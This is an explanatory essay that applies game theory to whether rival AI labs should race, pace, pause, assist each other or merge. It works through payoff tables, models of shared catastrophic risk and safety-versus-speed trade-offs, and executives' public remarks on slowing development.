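# Whether AI labs that distrust each other's safety practices should cooperate: the game theory

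## The decision a distrustful lab faces

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They sell competing products and hire from the same pool of researchers, and several of their chief executives have warned that a carelessly built system could end in disaster. Disaster here means an outcome so bad that every lab loses, whichever one caused it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, applies to this mix of rivalry and shared danger. The labs must decide whether to compete as hard as they can, hold back for each other, or help each other. That decision would be easier if they trusted one another's safety practices, but often they do not.

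Suppose lab A's system is about two months ahead of lab B's. A's researchers want three more months of safety testing before they train their next model, but if they take the time, B will probably overtake them. A's leadership also thinks B is reckless, because B releases its products early, its safety team is small, and its former employees tell bad stories about it. So A decides that the responsible course is to cut the testing short and stay ahead. Meanwhile, B's leadership has watched A announce one advance after another and concluded that A is reckless, so B cuts its own testing short for the same reason.

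If each lab believes the other is more likely to cause a disaster, at least one of them is wrong, though both may be right that the other is dangerous. Neither is well placed to judge, because each knows its own precautions in detail but sees its rival's only from outside, and each has an incentive to think well of itself. Some real labs have a history of distrust. In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons he left OpenAI, now Anthropic's main rival.

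### Six options and their costs

A lab in A's position can race, developing as fast as it can. Racing gives up time in which safety work might catch up, and its benefits are less certain than they look. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the usual rewards of arriving first: customers who find it hard to switch, and early claims on hardware, data and talent when those are scarce. It adds that a company arriving later can build on the front-runner's research and see more of the market and the law before it commits. The competition may also have no end point, in which case a lab that wins this year has to race again next year.

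The lab can instead pace itself, developing models only as fast as its safety work advances. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting"; labs keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. This uses up some of the lab's lead. For example, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the first long stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay was mainly meant to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. If its rival did not speed up, a lab two months ahead would still lead after a six-week delay, but a lab one month ahead would fall behind.

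Pausing means halting development with the option to resume. It gives up more of the lead in return for more time, and the value of that time depends on what researchers can do with it. Amodei has changed his view on whether slowing down in general is useful. He argues that it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

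A lab can also give its rival safety methods, staff, computing power or other help while the two remain separate. This hands over part of the lab's advantage. Sharing safety methods probably gives up the least, and Amodei counts on other companies adopting the techniques that Anthropic publishes. Sharing staff or computing power is riskier because the rival can use them to develop AI faster.

Merging ends the race between the two labs, but each loses its independence and power becomes more concentrated. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, quoted in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, names "one lab ending up with too much power" as a danger in its own right.

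Finally, the lab can stop building such systems. It then loses its revenue and most of its influence, while the company it distrusts keeps building them. Amodei founded Anthropic on the bet that a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part. A lab that doubts its own participation lowers the risk has a reason to leave, though few labs probably doubt this.

Some of these options combine. A could pace and assist at once, or race while publishing everything it learns about safety.

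### What "distrust" can mean

When A's leadership says that it does not trust B, it may doubt B's ability, benevolence or integrity, and these doubts call for different remedies. The distinction comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a standard account of trust at work. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trust to those three qualities, which can vary independently. The model concerns two individuals, such as an employee and a manager, so applying it to companies is an analogy, though a useful one.

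A may think that B means well but has poor safety methods, with tests that miss things. This is a doubt about ability, and Mayer and colleagues stress that ability is specific to a domain, so a lab can be very good at training models and bad at protecting them from thieves. Help makes sense in this case, because if A gives B better tests and B uses them, A has less reason to distrust B.

Or A may think that B's aims are bad, and worry that B's system would work exactly as B intended. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman's description of the extreme case, in which one person or company uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everybody else. Better safety methods do nothing for this worry and may make it worse, since they raise the chance that B succeeds. A limit on what any single lab may do with such a system would help, as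 would a share in controlling it.

The remaining complaint is that B would break a promise. For example, B might agree to a three-month delay and then train in secret. B could do this even with good aims, because if it sincerely believes that A is dangerous, it can see breaking the agreement as a duty. A related fear is that B would not stop even when stopping would serve its own interest, perhaps because its leaders misjudge the danger. The remedies for a suspected promise-breaker are inspection and penalties. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each lab, with the same access as employees, is one such remedy. It would do little about bad aims that a lab openly declares.

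Labs can cooperate without settling all three complaints. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often cooperate with someone they do not trust when an outside power will punish deceit, when nothing important is at stake, or when the other party's own motives will lead it to do what they want anyway. Labs have something important at stake because a disaster is possible. Punishment needs an enforcer, which labs may or may not have. That leaves the rival's own motives, which game theory offers a way to write down.

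### How to read a payoff table

Suppose each lab can only pace or race, and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table below gives the payoffs for every combination. A's choice picks the row and B's choice picks the column. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number is better. The numbers come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), which is about cooperation in general, with the labels changed to fit the labs.

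| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

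Both labs racing is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If A switches to pacing while B keeps racing, A's payoff drops from 2 to 1. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as this one is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the payoffs in this table temptation (4), reward (3), punishment (2) and sucker's payoff (1). Any numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma. The labs don't have to be selfish, because the payoffs can stand for whatever each lab cares about. Two labs that care only about the safety of the world can face the same dilemma if each thinks the world is safer with itself in the lead.

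Skyrms' main subject is another game, which he takes from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can go off alone after a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. The stag is worth 4 to each if both stay at their posts, and a hunter who waits for it alone gets nothing. With pacing in the place of the stag and racing in the place of the hare, the table looks like this:

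| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A does better by pacing if B paces (4 against 3), and by racing if B races (3 against 0). There are two equilibria, a good one where both labs pace and a poor one where both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, where cooperating is each player's better choice only if the other cooperates.

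Distrust affects A's decision only in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A races even if it is certain that B will pace, so more trust changes nothing. In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. If A puts that probability at *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3, so A should pace only if *p* is above three-quarters. A lab that thinks the chances are even will race, and so will an equally doubtful rival, although both would be better off if they both paced.

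Repetition can also turn one game into the other. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and supposes that each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. He allows two strategies: always race, or pace until the other side races and then race for good. Adding up the payoffs over the expected rounds gives a new table.

| | B paces until crossed | B always races |
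|---|---|---|
| **A paces until crossed** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **A always races** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is an assurance game. A lab no longer benefits from racing against a rival that will retaliate, because it gains in one round but loses cooperation in all later ones. A still needs to trust B, since with these numbers it should cooperate only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Labs have particular reason to worry about that, since a disaster or a lead that nobody can close would end the series of rounds.

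Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and four of them change the payoffs in tables like these. Labs can gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more from mutual defection, lose less by cooperating alone, or gain less by defecting alone. In the stag-hunt table, for instance, if the payoff for both labs racing falls from 3 to 1, the confidence A needs that the other lab will cooperate falls from three-quarters to one half. The fifth condition, high trust, raises each lab's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

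Giving each lab only two choices drastically simplifies the six options. Game theorists have also studied versions with an exit, such as the optional prisoner's dilemma described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Either player can decline to play, and both then receive a payoff between the punishment for joint defection and the reward for joint cooperation. Joint defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player does better by leaving. This model fits a lab less well than a trader who can walk away from a bad bargain, because the rival keeps building after the lab stands aside, and a disaster would affect both.

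### From the tables to the labs of 2026

Knowing that labs are racing is not enough to tell which payoff table describes them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Whether hurrying helps anyone in the city depends on what is inside the horse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, makes the choice of game depend on the probability of disaster.

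Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubts that other companies will catch up. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab SpaceXAI, all said that development should slow down. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, notes that any leading lab could in theory slow down at any time. But the proposed plans depend on the labs acting together, and competition at home and with China stands in the way. Altman says that labs don't need to wait for a law before they act, yet Curi, Mills and Fried's (2026) report for the news site Axios is titled *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Since OpenAI could slow down on its own, it has reason to beg only if it fears what its rivals would do next.

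A lab that distrusts a rival's safety practices has to answer several questions in order. It must first work out which game it is in and how much a close rival reduces safety on both sides. It must then predict what a lab that has fallen behind will do, because a leading lab needs some idea of this to decide sensibly whether to slow down. If slowing down looks worthwhile, it must judge how much trust an agreement to stop would need, and whether to help the rival, merge with it or get out of its way. Finally, it must find a way to show the rival that a slowdown is real, and word a commitment that binds each lab only as long as the other keeps to it.

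## Working out which game the labs are in

Two labs deciding whether to race or pause may be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and they can move from one to the other as their estimate of the danger changes. The August 2026 essay uses a small model to show how the game depends on the probability of disaster. If both labs pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one races alone, it finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability *p*, in which case both labs get *D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. *W* is positive, while *L* and *D* are negative. The table shows lab A's average payoffs, and lab B's mirror them.

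| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD* |
| **A races** | (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* | (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD* |

If B races, A does better by racing too, because that gives A an even chance of being the winner and leaves the risk of disaster where it was. The interesting column is the one where B pauses. There A gets 0 by pausing, so racing is the worse choice if (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* is below 0. Writing |*D*| for the size of the loss, this happens when *p* is greater than

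*p\** = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma below *p\** and an assurance game above it. *p\** is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

Neither *L* nor the odds of winning appears in the formula, so a lab's dread of its rival winning cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much the lab must trust the rival before it is willing to pause.

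The common argument that "if we don't build it, they will" treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Under the formula, that can be right if a lab thinks its methods are safe enough to keep *p* very low, or if it puts an enormous value on winning. A chief executive who expects powerful AI to cure ageing within their own lifetime may see a long pause as a death sentence, so for them *W* could be close to |*D*|. But the essay points out that Amodei and Musk have both given odds of 10 per cent or more for an AI takeover. Anyone who accepts those odds is, by their own estimates, in an assurance game if they think losing control of the future is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

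### When each lab thinks the other more dangerous

The essay uses the same *p* for both labs, but a lab that distrusts its rival's safety practices would assign the rival a higher *p*. The essay does not cover this case, though its table is easy to extend. Suppose *W* is 1, *L* is −1 and *D* is −9, and A puts the risk from its own system at 20 per cent and the risk from B's at 40 per cent.

If A races alone, it gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. If B races alone, A gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−9) = −4.2. If both race, either could win, so A gets the average of the two, −2.6. Joint pausing is still an equilibrium, because if B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and −1 by racing.

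Let *q* be the probability that B pauses. Pausing is then worth −4.2(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth −*q* − 2.6(1 − *q*). Pausing is better when *q* is greater than 1.6(1 − *q*), so for pausing to be the better choice, A must be more than about 62 per cent (1.6/2.6) sure that B will pause. The next table compares this with the case where A thinks the risks are equal.

| A's payoff | A puts B's risk at 20% | A puts B's risk at 40% |
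|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | −1 | −1 |
| Only B races | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| Both race | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| **Confidence A needs that B will pause** | **44%** | **62%** |

The top two rows, which determine whether joint pausing is an equilibrium, are the same in both columns because B's risk matters only if B races. Joint pausing is therefore still an equilibrium when a lab distrusts its rival's safety practices, but it is harder to reach. A lab that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to pause would pause if it thought the risks were equal, but race if it thought the rival was twice as dangerous. This effect is limited, because with these numbers A would pause if it were at least 80 per cent sure that B would too, even if it were certain that B's system would end in disaster.

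A's opinion of its own safety can do more harm to cooperation. If A puts its own risk at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and A races even when certain that B will pause. Seeing this, B does better by racing too. One overconfident lab is therefore enough to eliminate the cooperative equilibrium, whatever the other believes. Because labs have an incentive to think well of themselves, overconfidence is probably a bigger obstacle than their distrust of each other.

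The three complaints that A might have about B affect different parts of the calculation. If A doubts B's ability, it assigns a higher risk to B's system. If A doubts B's aims, *L* gets worse, because A would dread a world in which B's system works as intended. These two doubts can have the same effect. If A thinks both labs' risks are 20 per cent but puts *L* at −3, it again gets −4.2 when B races alone, and again needs 62 per cent confidence. Both doubts raise the confidence that A needs, while a doubt about B's integrity lowers *q*, the confidence that A has, without changing any payoff.

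### When a shared disaster drops out of the choice

One argument against all this is that fear of disaster does not restrain a race at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Tan has states in mind, but the argument also applies to companies. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. In the winner-takes-all version, a player that deploys first pays a deployment cost, then gets the prize if its system is safe or suffers the disaster if it is not. A player that waits gets no prize and faces the same disaster with the same probability. The expected harm from disaster is the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on the prize and the deployment cost.

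Suppose the prize is worth 1, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, and deploying subtracts 0.1 from a player's payoff while disaster subtracts 9. Deploying is worth 0.8 − 1.8 − 0.1 = −1.1, and waiting is worth −1.8. The player therefore deploys, though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If disaster subtracted 99 instead, deploying would be worth −19.1 and waiting −19.8, so the gap would still be 0.7.

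Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes that are large enough to make a player deploy before its rival but too small to justify the risk. In the first example, the range runs from 0.125 to about 2.4. A worse disaster widens the range by raising the top while the bottom stays the same. Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work, and that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race.

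The algebra is correct, and *D* also cancels in the essay's table when B races. If both risks are 20 per cent, A gains 0.8 by racing too, and it would gain the same 0.8 if *D* were −99. But Tan assumes that when one lab waits, the other deploys, whereas the essay allows both to wait. If both wait, there is no risk of disaster to cancel the risk A would add by racing.

An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference between the two models' results to timing. The RAND model covers the choice of whether to start racing, while Tan's covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". Tan also contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a player that holds its fire survives,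 so the more destructive a war would be, the more a player would need to gain before striking first. A lab that knows its rival has paused is much closer to the nuclear case. Tan accepts something similar, saying that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would go back to weighing the full harm of a disaster.

So the cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy whenever the lab waits, and for the labs of 2026 that is open to question. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model shows that a lab in the middle of a race can still choose its speed. A lab may still face a rival that would never stop, and how likely it thinks that is will determine how much trust an agreement needs.

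The disaster terms also match only if waiting does nothing to improve safety. In Tan's model, safety improves the longer researchers work on it, but Tan compares deploying with waiting at a single moment and sets aside the value of waiting for future research. If A's waiting gave both labs another six months of safety work before anyone deployed, the risk would be lower if A waited, and the disaster terms would no longer match.

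The cancellation also depends on the second racer adding no danger. Tan's game ends when the first player deploys, and the essay likewise assumes that only the winner's system matters. Suppose instead that each lab's system carries an independent 20 per cent risk of disaster. If both labs race, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 per cent, and with *D* at −9, A's average payoff is about −3.2. If A pauses while B races, A's average payoff is −2.6, so A does better by pausing even if B is certain to race. It is hard to say how far this applies to real labs, because that depends on whether the first very powerful system would prevent or neutralise the next one. If it would not, the case for racing is much weaker than either model implies.

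Tan's two remedies work by breaking the symmetry. The first is a large deposit that a lab forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, so only the deployer bears the cost. The second is a rule for sharing the prize. If the two players split it equally, neither gains by being first.

#### Unequal beliefs bring the disaster back

If A thinks that B's system is more dangerous than its own, deploying first and waiting no longer carry the same risk, so the risks no longer cancel out. Tan finds that the advantage of deploying first grows by the cost of disaster times the difference between the two risks, and calls this increase the "saviour premium". If A puts the risk at 20 per cent for its own system and 40 per cent for B's, and a disaster costs 9, the premium is 1.8, which raises the advantage of deploying first from 0.7 to 2.5. A would then want to deploy first even if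 the prize were worth nothing. Since the premium is proportional to the cost of disaster, the lab that fears disaster most has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this logic in the reasons that Amodei, Musk and Altman have given for taking part in the race. The same logic would give a lab that thought its rival safer a reason to let the rival go first.

In the essay's table the effect is milder, because the rival may pause, but it is still strong. Suppose the disaster in the earlier example is 99 times as bad as winning is good, instead of nine times. If A thinks both labs' risks are 20 per cent, the greater fear of disaster makes cooperation easy, and the confidence A needs that B will pause falls from 44 per cent to 4 per cent. If A thinks B's risk is 40 per cent and its own is still 20, the figure falls only from 62 to 36 per cent. However terrible the disaster, it never falls below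 one-third, which is the difference between the two risks divided by their sum. A lab that thought its rival three times as dangerous as itself would always need at least an even chance that the rival would pause.

Persuading a rival that disaster would be terrible helps a great deal if the two labs agree on how safe each of them is. If they disagree, narrowing that disagreement may help more.

### Two models built for states

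The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar case about races between countries in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is not in any actor's own interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They ask readers to consider only the order of these payoffs, and they then revise two of them.

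Their first change is to cut the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Some of these could happen without any system escaping control. The winner could use a perfectly obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems because competition rewards it. A lab that estimates *p* only from tests of whether its models follow instructions will therefore underestimate it.

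They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not give its first owner lasting control over everyone else. Competitors might be only slightly behind, or might steal the model. In the crossover formula, this means a smaller *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5 while *D* stays at −9, *p\** drops from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after both changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, an actor gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so an actor with any doubt that the rival will hold back should still race. But the dangers that lowered the payoff for joint racing also threaten an actor that races alone, and lowering its payoff from 3 to 2 to reflect them makes the table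 an assurance game. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to do the same. They also note that extinction may be much worse than defeat, which would strengthen the case against racing.

The paper takes no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race, because it treats such certainty as unrealistic. It mainly replies that one side's choice affects the other's. A lab that races persuades its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so may cause the racing it feared.

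Dung also co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a formal model of two states that each choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a moratorium carries none. A state that pauses can still win, unlike in the essay's model, because safe development just takes longer. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be greater than that. The outcome also depends on who is ahead, how much of the prize the loser misses, and how far chance decides the winner.

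Their formulas give the following thresholds for two sides that are level with each other.

| | Races whatever the rival does | Pauses only if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little chance involved | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more chance involved | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little chance involved | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

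Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Trust is the assurance game, and it covers a wide range of costs when the winner takes all and chance plays little part. The essay's example is also a Trust game. On this scale a safe win is 1, a safe loss is 0 and joint pausing is worth one half, so a disaster of −9 in the earlier tables becomes a *C* of 4. The two models therefore produce the same game for this example, despite different assumptions about what a pause gives up. In both, racing can be the only equilibrium when the cost of disaster is low, so neither completely rules out the prisoner's dilemma.

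When one side is well ahead, the model has a fourth outcome, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the trailing side races to overtake it. A leading lab has to consider that possibility before it slows down.

The model is less helpful with distrust because it assumes that both sides create the same risk when they race and think a catastrophe would be equally bad. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how bad it would be to future work. They do argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe has been rising since 2023, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. If so, players have been moving out of Preemption and towards Trust, but that evidence concerns the public and governments more than the people who run labs.

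### What the heads of two labs said at Davos

In January 2026, interviewers at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos came close to asking the heads of two labs which game they were in. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. Hassabis replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

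Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need some coordination. Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, answered, "I prefer your timelines," and later said he wished for five to ten years.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) introduces its model of competing firms with these remarks, presented as a single exchange in which Amodei agrees with Hassabis by saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's January report, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, also quotes Amodei agreeing with Hassabis in these words, but places the pause question in a different panel. The World Economic Forum's transcript attributes the words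 to Hassabis, replying to Minton Beddoes's suggestion that everyone should hope for more time. That transcript was generated by speech-recognition software and may name the wrong speaker. Whoever said the words, both men wanted a slower pace, but only Hassabis was answering a question about a pause.

Fudenberg and Koh also quote Amodei on how hard it is to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down", and take this as a comment on rival firms. In the transcript, "they" are geopolitical adversaries. Amodei went on to say that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, what remained would be a competition "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". So at that point Amodei thought the harder problem was between countries. But he was talking about a rival he seems to respect, and his confidence may not extend to OpenAI.

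Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. Fudenberg and Koh read similar remarks as a sign of a coordination problem. In their model of two firms over time, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

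The remarks fit both games, because players in either one prefer joint pausing to joint racing and refuse to pause alone. The games differ in whether a lab would stop once it was sure that the others had. Chang's question came closest to testing this, but a lab that advocates a joint pause might not keep to one. A better test would be to ask each lab how likely it thinks its own system is to cause a disaster, and how bad that would be compared with winning.

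## Estimating how much safety a close rival costs

The payoff tables so far use a fixed number for the risk from each lab's system. In practice a lab can partly control that risk by deciding how much testing and protection to finish before it moves on. But when a rival is close, each month spent on safety makes the lab more likely to lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small model of this trade-off.

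In the model, *n* labs compete to finish first. Each has a capability *c*, the talent, money and other resources that make it fast, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A lab gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe success is worth half as much to a lab as its own, and at 1 it is worth no more than a disaster.

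One unit of capability is the lead that a lab would use up by going from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety took ten months of extra work, a lab two months ahead of its rival would have a lead of 0.2. Each lab's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a lab gains little by taking fewer precautions. The labs take almost no precautions when *μ* is close to 0, because their safety levels then decide who wins.

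### When no lab knows who is ahead

Suppose that no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

With nothing to tell them apart, all the labs choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one lab lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the lab gains *εes*/*μ*. The price is an extra chance *ε* of disaster, which the lab pays only if it was going to win anyway, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Labs stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

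*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is 1, two labs each choose a safety of 0.5, and five labs choose 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, two labs choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. Extra rivals make each lab less careful because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to pay for its own carelessness.

### When every lab knows who is ahead

Now suppose that every lab knows every capability, and call the leader's advantage over the second-placed lab the gap. To overtake, the trailing lab must set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety is *s*, the most the trailing lab can get by overtaking is just under *s* − gap. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

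*s* − gap ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ gap/*e*.

The leader wants its system to work, so it picks the highest safety level at which the trailing lab will not undercut it. This level is gap/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the trailing lab gets a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader tried a safety of 0.5, the trailing lab could overtake with a safety of almost 0.3, which beats the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. So a leader that would be completely safe on its own accepts a 60 per cent risk of disaster because it has a rival two months behind. On the ten-month scale, each further month of lead would add 0.2 to the leader's safety, so a rival five months behind would not reduce it at all.

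This is the best case. The trailing lab expects to lose, so it gains nothing directly from its own precautions, but they affect how careful the leader can be while staying ahead. If the trailing lab drops all its precautions, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2. The trailing lab then gets 0.1 instead of 0.2, so it has a reason to stay careful even though it expects to lose.

### When each lab knows only its own capability

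The third case has each lab keep its capability secret. A lab with capability *c* then chooses

*s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two labs, enmity at 1 and *μ* at 1, this is *c*/2. The strongest possible lab chooses 0.5, exactly what it would have chosen knowing nothing, and every weaker lab chooses less. A lab that knows it is weak will probably lose, so its own carelessness will probably never matter, but the extra speed might still win it the race.

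The table gives the average risk of disaster in each case when *μ* is 1.

| | No lab knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Every lab knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labs, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 labs, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 labs, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 labs, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are useless as forecasts because they depend on *μ*, which nobody has measured for real labs. Comparing them is more informative. Halving enmity lowers the risk much more with two labs than with five. Fewer labs are safer in every column, which is one argument for mergers. But if labs know only their own capabilities and *μ* is high, extra labs reduce the risk, because a weak lab rarely wins against many rivals. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two labs and about 1 per cent with five.

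### Why more information can raise the risk

Ignorance is the safest case in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". But once labs know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. In the table, it makes no difference at an enmity of 1 and lowers the risk at 0.5. It raises the risk when capability matters more. With two labs and an enmity of 1, raising *μ* to 2 gives a risk of 33 per cent if capabilities are secret and 42 per cent if they are public. At a *μ* of 4, the figures are 8 and 23 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than secrecy until *μ* reaches about 1.7.

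The reason is that only weak labs take big risks when capabilities are secret, so a reckless winner appears only if every lab is weak. When capabilities are public, even two very strong labs take big risks if they are close together. As *μ* grows, it becomes very unlikely that all the labs are weak, while the chance that the top two are close falls more slowly.

The labs of 2026 are close in capability and know a good deal about one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models' performance, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in first place is about seven weeks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) also finds an increasingly crowded frontier, using data from a site where people compare models'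 answers. These rankings cover only released models. A lab's internal systems may be further along, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models them as hidden from rivals until some time after they exist. Real labs are therefore somewhere between the second and third columns of the table. Raman and colleagues also find that developers keep distinct strengths and that usage is spreading across more of them. If a lab can lose the race and keep its customers, it has less reason to fear losing, so commercial enmity should be lower.

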